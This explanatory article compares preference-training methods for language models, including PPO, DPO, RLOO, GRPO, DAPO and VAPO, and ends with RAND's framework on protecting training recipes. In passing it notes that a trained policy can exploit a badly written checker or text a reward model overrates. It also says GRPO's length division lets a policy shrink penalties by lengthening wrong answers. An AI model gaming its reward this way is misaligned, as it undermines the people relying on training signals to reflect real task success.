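The programming runs were also longer, with 16 passes over the prompts instead of five, so a poor setting had more time to hurt the results. Xu's team didn't test any of these explanations. The two experiments used models of different sizes, and a gain of 0.012 on a learned scoring scale can't be compared directly with 26 percentage points on program tests.

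On the dialogue task, raising PPO's β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the reward from 0.718 to 0.629, about seven times the effect of the three additions combined. DPO's reward stayed between 0.597 and 0.611 for every β from 0.05 to 0.2. A newcomer who chose a β of 0.2 for PPO would therefore have lost most of its advantage over DPO.

Someone copying these runs would still have had questions. The appendix lists a higher learning rate for the policy (1e-5) than for the value network (5e-6), while OpenRLHF's list of tricks recommends the opposite. The policy's rate is also 20 times the one in the PPO-max experiments. The appendix doesn't specify how fast the reference model follows the policy, so a reader has to look for it in the code.

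### Head-to-head results

Xu and colleagues compared PPO with standard and iterative DPO. In iterative DPO, the current model generates new responses, a reward model or program tests label them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The CodeContests figures come from a harder set of programming problems. For each problem, the model generated 1,000 programs, and the team checked them on public tests and then ran ten of them on the hidden tests.

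| | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue reward | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| APPS introductory, 34B model | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, 34B model | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

When GPT-4 compared dialogue responses directly, PPO won 42% of the time and DPO 30%, with 28% ties. The comparison used only 100 prompts, and two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Human judges gave a similar result, 45% to 29%, which makes chance a less likely explanation. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 38% to 33% with human judges.

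The result on CodeContests is much more dramatic but harder to interpret. PPO scored 22.4%, beating the 16.4% of DeepMind's AlphaCode, a larger model. The DPO model scored 0%, writing meaningless fragments of code after a single pass over the data. It could solve 15% of the problems before that pass, so the training must have broken it, and the failure may reflect these particular settings as much as the method. The team tried several batch sizes but kept the learning rate and β fixed. They don't describe trying a supervised term or dividing by length, two changes that DPO's adopters use against similar problems.

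The methods also learned from different information. DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset, while PPO used test results for programs its own policy had written. On APPS, iterative DPO did learn from the model's own programs, but only five per problem, and if none passed, the team substituted a correct solution from the dataset. With the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, the SFT model solved slightly more problems than PPO at every level of APPS, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that PPO surpassed the other methods in every case.

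### Training data that doesn't match the model

DPO did better when its training pairs resembled what the model would write. Xu's team showed this with SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. In each pair, they marked the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. They started with a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers.

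| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after more SFT, on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs where both responses are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs where both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, second round | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
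| PPO after more SFT | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the rise from 55.4% to 71.8% to a better match between the model and the data, but the extra supervised training also taught the model to give safe answers directly. Elsewhere, the paper reports a safety rate of 52.1% for an SFT model that appears to be this one. If it is, about 10 of the 16 points came from a safer starting model. DPO then added 20 points to the matched model and 14 to the unmatched one, so the match helped, but by less than the full 16-point rise suggests.

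Filtering also involved a trade-off. Only pairs of safe responses taught the model to be helpful, and removing them sharply reduced helpfulness. PPO's helpfulness fell even further, and the model often declined to answer.

The clearest evidence for the effect comes from programming. DPO solved 0.24% of APPS problems when it started from the pretrained 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, and 12.8% when it started from the same model after supervised training. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1% respectively, so it depended much less on the starting point. A newcomer using DPO therefore needed to know, as the Stanford team did, to fine-tune the model on similar data first.

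*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) gives a more recent example on Anthropic's dialogue data. A Qwen chat model trained directly with DPO won only 46.9% of its decided comparisons with the original model. Adding supervised training before DPO raised this to 82.0%, but supervised training alone reached 79.0%, so here too most of the gain came from the supervised training. A Gemma model followed the same pattern with smaller differences, winning 47.1% with DPO alone, 50.1% with supervised training alone, and 54.2% with supervised training followed by DPO.

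### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

In June 2024, Hamish Ivison, Nathan Lambert and colleagues published their own comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used for PPO. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that people in industry had told him privately that PPO could beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average", and that the team wanted to find out whether using DPO was holding it back. The team wrote a new PPO program in JAX to test this.

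Lambert summarizes the results for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as a series of changes to its average benchmark score:

| Change | Effect on average score |
|---|---|
| DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, compared with the SFT model | +1.3 |
| UltraFeedback in place of Anthropic's data | +2.9 |
| PPO in place of DPO, on the same data | +1.2 |
| A 70-billion-parameter reward model | Better on some benchmarks, no reliable gain |
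| More reasoning prompts | No reliable gain |

Data therefore mattered most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. This comparison is fairer to the algorithms than the CodeContests one, because DPO and PPO were trained on the same preferences. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the PPO update, since PPO also used a separate reward model, generated new responses and took more computing power. Lambert wrote that the team had less success with PPO on other base models, and that the PPO models were still long-winded and "a little unhinged". PPO also didn't outperform DPO in the team's later Tülu 3 runs.

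Later papers have cited this study for quite different conclusions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites it as evidence that DPO can match PPO with high-quality preference data. But UltraFeedback was the better dataset in Lambert's series, and PPO still scored 1.2 points higher than DPO when trained on it. The 2026 paper also compares an 8% gain from better data with a 2.5% gain from PPO, but these are the largest gains in particular benchmark categories, and the average gains differ by less.

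### Equal budgets for every method

Researchers at Google gave each method the same amount of tuning. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each algorithm they chose three settings and tried three values of each. They then used a reward model as judge to compare the best version with the SFT model:

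| Win rate against the SFT model, 7B judge | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

This is the best recent evidence in DPO's favor, but the DPO here was online, so it had the advantage of collecting new preferences during training, which ordinary DPO lacks. The judge was right only about 70% of the time, and with 200 prompts, each win rate is uncertain by about seven points either way.

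The equal budget also affected the methods differently. For PPO, the team varied the learning rate, the KL penalty and the sampling temperature, but not batch size or advantage normalization, which had fixed PPO's poor performance on programming problems. Equal budgets are a reasonable rule for someone choosing a method with limited time, but they don't show how well PPO can perform when experts tune it.

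Spangher and colleagues list a best β of 0 for DPO on both summarization tasks. In the standard loss, a β of 0 makes the margin zero for every pair, so the model would learn nothing. Their program must use the number differently. Several of the best learning rates they list for other methods are 0.5 millionths, which isn't one of the three rates they describe trying.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) also compares PPO with DPO on small models. PPO scored higher than DPO on SmolLM-3B (4.94 against 4.70) and lower on Llama-3.2-3B (6.23 against 6.45). This is weak evidence that the methods are equal, because neither one moved either model more than 0.14 points from its starting score, and with changes that small the results would be close even if one algorithm were better.

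### The same loss with fresh responses

PPO and DPO differ both in their loss and in where their responses come from. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the second difference by using DPO's loss throughout. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. Offline DPO used the original human comparisons. For online DPO, they trained a reward model on those comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one. Both versions used the same starting SFT model, settings and number of updates.

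Online DPO did better than offline DPO across three random seeds, with GPT-4o as judge. A further round of online DPO also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human judgments. The team had spent a lot of time tuning the offline version, so poor settings probably don't explain its worse results. PPO's clipping, value network and advantages can't explain the difference, because neither version used them.

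The result is surprising because the reward model contains no information beyond the comparisons. The team proved that online and offline training should reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards and both training procedures find the best solution. They suggest that the difference arises when data is limited, because recognizing a good summary is simpler than writing one and therefore easier to learn. In their tests, as in Huang's, separate reward models ranked new pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward. The explanation fits their results, but they tested it mainly on summarization. Online training also took more compute, since it needed a reward model and 25 samples for each post.

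Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) found a similar gap with a different design in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They used the same reward model to label the pairs for offline and online DPO, so the main difference was how recently the policy had written the responses. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, offline DPO reached a win rate of 53.2% on a length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval, and online DPO reached 83.1%. Updating the model that wrote the responses only once every ten steps gave 81.6%, so the responses didn't have to come from the latest version of the policy. On a set of 500 math problems the gap was smaller, with 53.7% for offline DPO and 58.7% for online DPO.

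The gap also depends on the task. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) found that an online method without a value network beat DPO by 8.9 points on grade-school math with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On harder math problems, the gap among all the methods shrank to about half a point. Li did not run the online method at 7 billion parameters. Neither this study nor those by Swamy's and Lanchantin's teams trained a PPO model.

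### What outsiders could get from PPO

The programming results are the most direct test of whether DPO matched PPO only when PPO was run the way outsiders could run it. On introductory APPS problems, a team would have found iterative DPO 16 points better than PPO without the three additions, but 10 points worse than PPO with them.

This explanation fits dialogue less well, because plain PPO already had a higher reward than DPO there. But even plain PPO depended on a working program, a suitable β and a team that knew how to run it. The public PPO model that the Stanford team had tested a year earlier did no better than a base model that had no preference training. Outsiders' results with PPO ranged from failure to a clear lead over DPO, depending on who ran it.

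If Lambert's contacts in industry were right that PPO's gain was more than 5%, even his team's PPO was missing something in 2024, because it led DPO by only 1.2 points. Interconnects also reports that people in the field considered the open tools for large-scale RLHF largely broken. But nobody backed the 5% claim with a benchmark or a published result, so outsiders couldn't check it. Google's results also show that a large company's resources didn't guarantee good results from PPO.

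Part of PPO's lead came from generating and scoring fresh responses, which DPO's loss can also use. In Xu's dialogue experiment, iterative DPO closed about 63% of the reward gap between DPO and PPO. But iterative DPO brings back the reward model and repeated text generation, along with the details of sampling and scoring that offline DPO had made unnecessary.

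## Online training without a value network, and the effort to reproduce DeepSeek-R1

DPO simplified RLHF by giving up online sampling. Later comparisons suggest that such sampling was part of what made PPO work. In February 2024, two papers proposed keeping online sampling and dropping the value network instead. Both replaced the network with an average, which needs no training.

### The rest of the group as a baseline

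If the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, their average reward can serve as the baseline that the value network would otherwise predict. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied an estimator from 2019 called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) to RLHF. It compares each response with the average of the others. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantages are

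$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j \qquad\qquad \hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four responses, and the first and last are right:

| Response | Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −1 |
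| 3 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

RLOO and GRPO reinforce the same responses and differ only in the scale of their advantages. RLOO multiplies the reward minus the group average by $G/(G-1)$, or 4/3 here. GRPO divides the same difference by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards, so its scale varies from prompt to prompt. The GRPO formula doesn't specify which standard deviation to use. The GRPO column uses the population standard deviation, 0.5, but PyTorch's default is the sample standard deviation, 0.58, which changes the advantages to 0.87 and −0.87. With the 64 responses per question that DeepSeek used, the difference is under 1%.

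The methods use these numbers differently. RLOO treats the whole response as one action. It subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and multiplies the gradient of the response's log probability by the advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective for each token but gives every token of a response the same advantage. If $c_{i,t}$ is the clipped objective for token $t$ of response $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of tokens in that response, GRPO maximizes

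$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{c_{i,1}+c_{i,2}+\dots+c_{i,n_i}}{n_i}$$

with the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss. By the rule of thumb used earlier for memory, either method needs about 140 gigabytes for 7-billion-parameter models, compared with PPO's 252. In exchange, the policy has to write several responses to each prompt.

### Safeguards that preference training could do without

Ahmadian and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, argued that PPO was built for policies that start from random weights, which one bad update can ruin. A language model is already trained when RLHF begins, and only a few tokens are likely at each step, so its updates should be much less erratic. They tested this with reward models trained on human preferences from OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's dialogue data.

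First they lowered λ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, which made PPO's advantages rely more on the value network's predictions. The reward fell steadily. Then they turned off clipping for both the policy and the value network, and learning hardly changed. PPO had been clipping less than 5% of the loss on average. Also removing the probability ratio helped slightly, if anything. These tests are good evidence about this setting because they changed parts of one working program. The clipping result also matches the Fudan experiments on chat models, where changing the clipping threshold had little effect.

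The comparison between finished models is weaker. GPT-4 chose between each model's text and a reference text:

| Win rate | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| One response, running average as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
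| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO beat PPO on all three tests, by as much as 32 points. But the Llama model trained with PPO wrote answers averaging only 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO and 104 for DPO. That run had probably gone wrong, since Xu's team got better dialogue results from PPO than from DPO two months later. RLOO's lead over DPO on Llama was about two points. The third row may be the most useful for a newcomer, because its method is about as simple as reinforcement learning gets and still beat this version of PPO on all three tests.

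### From reward models to checked answers

DeepSeek used GRPO for math, at first with a trained reward model. Training on about 144,000 questions raised its 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek updated the policy only once after each round of sampling, so the old and new policies were identical when the update was computed. Every probability ratio was therefore 1, and GRPO's clipping had no effect in those runs.

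DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used GRPO with rewards from rules that check the final answer. Unlike RLHF, this training uses no preference data, and the policy can't raise its score by finding text that a reward model overrates, although it can still exploit a badly written checker. Most later teams therefore also dropped the KL penalty, and with it the reference model. This leaves only the policy in memory, which takes about 112 gigabytes at 7 billion parameters.

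Online training without a value network is the simplest form on paper, but groups that tried to reproduce DeepSeek-R1 soon had trouble. The rewards are all-or-nothing, and the responses run to thousands of tokens.

### DAPO and the missing 17 points

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model on which DeepSeek had also reported results. They tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high school competition. DeepSeek had reached 47%, but the team reached only 30% with plain GRPO. They noted that others had run into similar problems and suggested that the R1 paper might have left out critical details.

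They closed the gap with four techniques, one of which has two parts:

| Change, in the order added | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Leave cut-off responses out of the loss | 36 | +6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | +2 |
| Penalize overlong responses gradually | 41 | +3 |
| Average the loss over tokens | 42 | +1 |
| Replace prompts that teach nothing | 50 | +8 |

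The first change concerns responses that reach the length limit. The program had been penalizing them, much as OpenAI's programs gave −1 to text that ended badly. That rule suits short summaries, which the model can easily learn to finish in time. But a long solution may be sound when the limit cuts it off, so penalizing it can train the policy to avoid good reasoning. Ignoring these responses during training raised the score by six points. The gradual penalty then replaced the abrupt one. It starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

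Raising the clipping limit addresses what the team calls entropy collapse, in which the policy's probabilities become so concentrated that its responses to a question are nearly identical. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before PPO's objective stops rewarding the increase. A token at 0.9 has no effective limit, because its ceiling would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore restricts unlikely tokens most. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. Over ten batches of maximum increases, an unlikely token could then become about 12 times as likely, instead of about 6 times.

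GRPO averages the loss within each response before averaging across responses, so a token in a 1,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of one in a 100-token response. The policy therefore gets little correction for rambling or repeating itself. Yu and colleagues weighted all tokens equally, which raised the score by only a point but kept response lengths under control.

The largest gain came from discarding prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong, and sampling more prompts until the batch is full. The responses to the discarded prompts have zero advantage, so they contribute nothing to the update. Such prompts become more common as the policy improves.

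The table can't show how much each technique contributes on its own, because the team added them in one order and reports no repeated runs. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the smaller gains could easily be noise even though the team averaged 32 attempts at each problem. The total gain of 20 points is too large to be noise. It is less clear that undisclosed details explain the whole gap to DeepSeek, which never released its training questions. Another ByteDance team reached 38.9% using GRPO on the same base model, with different data and a few dozen worked examples to start from.

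Yu and colleagues also worked to make answers checkable. Rules that parse formulas make mistakes, so they had a language model rewrite questions so that the answers were whole numbers. For example, where the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new question asks for the sum of the integers 11, 2 and 6 in that answer, which is 19. They released these 17,000 questions along with their code.

### Two divisions in the GRPO formula

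Four days after DAPO, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that two of GRPO's divisions distort training. One is the division by response length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token one, so the policy can reduce the penalty per token by making wrong answers longer. Among right answers, the division favors short ones. Liu's team suggested that this bias caused part of the growth in the length of R1's responses, which researchers had taken as a sign that the model was learning to reason. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same bias and finds that training on wrong answers contributes to it.

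The other is the division by the standard deviation. Suppose one of eight responses to a hard question is right, and four of eight to a medium one. Without the division, the sizes of the advantages add up to 1.75 for the hard question and 4 for the medium one. With the division, they add up to 5.3 and 8, so the hard question counts for relatively more, as would a very easy one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide that teaches such fixes by name, overstates this when it says that easy and hard prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones. Only the rare response to such a prompt gets a larger advantage, 2.65 compared with 1 in this example, and the average size is still smaller.

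Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". Its advantage is the same as RLOO's up to a constant factor. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Dr. GRPO matched GRPO's accuracy while producing much shorter wrong answers.

They then checked the PPO code in five open projects, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, the library that DAPO uses. All five divided the loss by response length, which the PPO objective does not call for, and some had done so before GRPO existed. Nobody seems to have chosen this deliberately, but everyone who installed the libraries got it. The team guessed that programmers had carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. In 2024, *DeepSeekMath* also included the division when it wrote out the PPO objective.

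The same paper describes a larger effect from the template, the fixed text around a question that tells a model how to answer. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five math benchmarks with no template, 26.5% with Qwen's own, and 0.0% with R1's. Reinforcement learning on suitable questions brought a smaller Qwen model to about 40% with any template. A team that started from R1's template could therefore report a large improvement that was mostly a recovery of accuracy lost to the template.

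### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

Other researchers at ByteDance went back to the value network. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that as soon as they began ordinary PPO training on a model that had learned to reason at length, its responses got shorter and its AIME score fell.

They traced this partly to how the value network is initialized. OpenAI set its value head to zero in 2019 but started the value network as a copy of the reward model in 2020, which became standard practice. Huang's reproduction had shown that a reward model's outputs before the end of a text are usually low, such as −4.63, −3.93, −1.83 and 0.24 before a final score of 0.65. A value network that starts with these outputs predicts a low score early on, and its predictions rise with each token. With λ at 0.95, the advantages of the last four tokens would be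 4.9, 4.4, 2.5 and 0.4, whatever the quality of the summary. Because earlier tokens get larger advantages, the policy learns to favor them and stops sooner.

In preference training this had done little visible harm. The Fudan team found that it made no lasting difference whether the value network started from the reward model or the SFT model. The error builds up less over a short summary, and the value network has time to correct itself. In long reasoning, the policy lost its most valuable behavior before the value network could correct itself.

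The other cause was the usual λ of 0.95. In responses this long, almost none of the final reward reached the early tokens, so the value network was learning almost entirely from its own predictions.

Yuan and colleagues fixed the first problem by training the value network on responses from the unchanged policy before starting PPO. They fixed the second by using separate values of λ, 1 for the value network's targets and slightly less for the policy. They called the result VC-PPO. With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, the AIME scores were:

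| Method | AIME score |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.6 |
| Value network trained first | 29.4 |
| Value network trained first, separate λ (VC-PPO) | 41.9 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |

With twice the length, VC-PPO reached 48.8 and GRPO 38.9. These fixes take only two sentences to describe, but each has a setting that someone has to find. In a separate test, training the value network beforehand for 50 steps gave a score of 20.6, 100 steps gave 30.1 and 150 steps gave 25.1. Setting the policy's λ to 0.99 gave 41.9, while setting it to 1 gave 29.4. Ahmadian's team had found that 1 worked best. Their responses were around a hundred tokens or less and received graded scores, so the noise from a high λ was probably much smaller.

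*VAPO* (2025), from the same company, combined these two fixes with five other techniques, several of them from DAPO. One sets the policy's λ according to the response's length $l$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

If α were 0.05, a 200-token response would get a λ of 0.9 and a 10,000-token response 0.998. VAPO's seven techniques raised PPO's score on AIME 2024 from 5 to 60.4, ten points above DAPO with the same base model, and none of VAPO's runs crashed. The best published score for that base model therefore came from a method with a value network, although a newcomer who tried plain PPO in early 2025 would have concluded that value networks don't work for reasoning.

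### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

The mismatch that OpenRLHF's guide warns about affects all of these methods, with or without a value network. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to using separate programs to generate text and compute gradients, which can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights.

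The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The two programs add in different orders, and even one program may change its order when the batch size changes.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the harm this mismatch does. The researchers wrote a generator, VeXact, whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. They then ran the same training on math problems once with vLLM and once with VeXact, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks.

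| | Training reward | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, around step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, later | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run improved at first and then collapsed, while the VeXact run kept improving. Since only the generator differed, this is strong evidence that rounding alone can make a run collapse. The team also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, and the vLLM version lost more than half its reward within 650 steps and later dropped to almost zero. The same happened with other random seeds.

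The usual diagnostics would have given an experienced practitioner no reason to suspect the generator. Many programs have the trainer recompute the old probabilities before the first update. The ratios then start at exactly 1, as they should, because the same software computes both probabilities. The KL divergence from the old policy also looked normal for about 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

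One correction weights each token by how much the two programs differ on it, up to a limit. Another discards responses whose total difference exceeds a limit. Together they came close to the VeXact run. The researchers note that without an exact reference, people mostly choose these limits by trial and error.

Rounding is only one source of the problem. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists others that would be familiar to anyone who had rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 code. If the sampler draws only from the most likely tokens, the probabilities it reports may differ from the ones it used, which resembles the old mistake with temperature. Converting tokens to text and back may also produce different tokens.

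### Which details matter at scale

By late 2025 there were dozens of named fixes, most of them tested in short runs. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly at Meta, finding out which still mattered in long ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems with checkable answers and fitted a curve to each run:

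$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the share of held-out problems solved after an amount of compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B$ at 2, a run makes 90% of its eventual gain by three times $C_{\text{mid}}$. The curve distinguishes details that change the ceiling from those that change only how fast a run approaches it.

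| Change to the recipe | Effect |
|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| CISPO or GSPO loss in place of DAPO's | Much higher ceiling |
| Larger batches or longer responses | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Dropping questions the policy nearly always solves | Higher ceiling |
| Dividing advantages by the group's spread, the batch's spread or nothing | Little difference |
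| More responses per question, same total batch | Little difference |

Changing the last layer's arithmetic moved the ceiling by 0.09, much more than the difference of about 0.02 among three separate runs of the final recipe. The change reduces the mismatch between sampler and trainer, which is worst in that layer. CISPO caps the weight of a token whose probability has moved too far, whereas PPO's clipping can remove the token from the update. The disputed division by the standard deviation made little difference here.

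Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then undid them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time, almost none of the reversals changed the ceiling. Going back to DAPO's loss lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77, which slows a run but doesn't keep it from reaching the same ceiling. Even removing the 32-bit layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though the layer still helped a larger one. The details had become substitutes for one another. People who copy the full recipe can therefore get one detail wrong with little harm, but people who adopt only part of it can't tell which details they need.

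Readers have also interpreted DAPO's token-level loss differently. *VAPO* describes it as an average over every token in the batch, but DAPO's formula averages over the tokens in the responses to one question, which is how Khatri's team read it. They tested both versions and found that the one in the formula had the higher performance ceiling.

Few groups could repeat such a study, since just one of its 16,000-GPU-hour runs would occupy an eight-GPU machine for almost three months. The authors write that progress tied to experiments on this scale "sidelines most of the academic community". In return, they offer the curve, which let them predict the end of a 100,000-GPU-hour run from its first half.

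Smaller studies from 2026 mostly find that the choice of formula matters less than the rest of the training setup. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) reports that a simplified GRPO beat the original on 17 of 27 tasks. If the two methods were equally good, the simpler one would still win at least that many about one time in eight, so the safer conclusion is that simplifying did no harm. Training collapsed, however, with either of two changes: leaving out wrong answers or using raw rewards without a baseline.

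Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on grade-school math and found the differences between GRPO variants no larger than those between random seeds. The prompt had a much larger effect. The untrained model solved 18.3% of problems when the prompt included three worked examples, and 0.08% when it didn't. At the lower rate, fewer than one in 150 groups of eight samples would contain a right answer, and the rest would provide no training signal. In Hou's experiments, leaving out clipping lowered the score by four to six points when the policy trained on older samples. Ahmadian's team could do without clipping because their policy had barely changed between sampling and updating.

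By November 2026, some of these fixes had become defaults. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) describes its training in one sentence, as GRPO with the Dr. GRPO loss and no KL penalty, and doesn't justify either choice further. But its researchers had to abandon another published setting, a constant learning rate. Others had reported that it was stable with large batches, but it caused failures with their batches of 64, and they needed a rate that rises briefly and then declines. Larger batches can speed up training or slow it down. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), increasing the batch size to 1,024 prompts cut the time to reach a target score by 29%, while 2,048 and 4,096 made it about 20% longer than with the starting batch size. The paper recommends retuning every setting that depends on batch size before judging the result.

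## Post-training recipes as secrets: RAND's framework and the xAI lawsuit

Khatri's team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to produce results that fit on a page, and published them. A company that pays for similar knowledge and keeps it private has a valuable secret that an employee could memorize, unless the recipe is too complicated for one person to remember.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), written for the research organization RAND, studies how AI developers could protect such knowledge. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or "design know-how" that materially improve an AI system. The definition covers both ideas and the code that implements them. It excludes model weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built that knowledge into its own private implementation.

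The RAND researchers include both PPO and DPO among their examples of insights applied after pretraining. Both formulas are public, so a company can now keep secret only its own settings, fixes and record of what failed. The researchers count knowing what doesn't work as part of an insight, and note that someone could pass on an insight in a 30-minute call.

### Six properties of PPO and DPO

The researchers describe six properties of an insight. Its size, the number of people who need access, the places where it is stored and its visibility to outsiders affect how easily it leaks. How well it transfers to other models and how long it stays valuable affect what it is worth to a thief. They don't rate particular algorithms. The ratings below are not RAND's but inferences from other groups' attempts to reproduce the two methods:

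| Property | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A page of equations and dozens of details | Four lines of code and about seven settings |
| Access | People working on reward models, text generation, training and labeling | A few people for training, more for the data |
| Medium | Code, and experience with failed runs | A formula, a row of settings and a dataset |
| Observability | Low: the finished model reveals little about how it was trained | Low, for the same reason |
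| Transferability | The method transfers well, its settings poorly | The loss transfers well, β and the learning rate less so |
| Shelf life | Years for OpenAI's 2020 summarizer | None for the loss, which its inventors published; about a year for some datasets |

The difference in size matters most when an insight leaks through conversation. Nobody could explain PPO-based RLHF in one sentence. But if a company had invented DPO and kept it secret, an employee could have given it away in one sentence by saying what replaces the score in the reward model's loss. A listener who knew RLHF could have written the program that evening, though finding good settings would have taken longer.

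People also mention only the details they know to be important. An OpenAI researcher describing the 2019 program would probably not have brought up where TensorFlow adds Adam's epsilon, because nobody had yet compared TensorFlow's version with PyTorch's. Collins's laser builders likewise didn't mention the length of a wire because they didn't know it mattered. A recipe that depends on many such details is therefore hard to leak casually, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

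It gives much less protection against someone who copies the code, which contains every setting, including those its programmers never thought about. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe can exist as code, internal documents and knowledge in people's heads, and that a thief can target any of them.

With DPO, more of the value lies in the preference data. The 334,302 pairs behind the largest Tülu 3 model would take up a little over a gigabyte if responses averaged 500 tokens, so someone could copy them onto a memory stick but not memorize them. The lessons learned in making the data are much shorter, and anyone who knows them can pass them on from memory. For example, Ai2 needed many training runs to find that the choice of AI judge hardly mattered.

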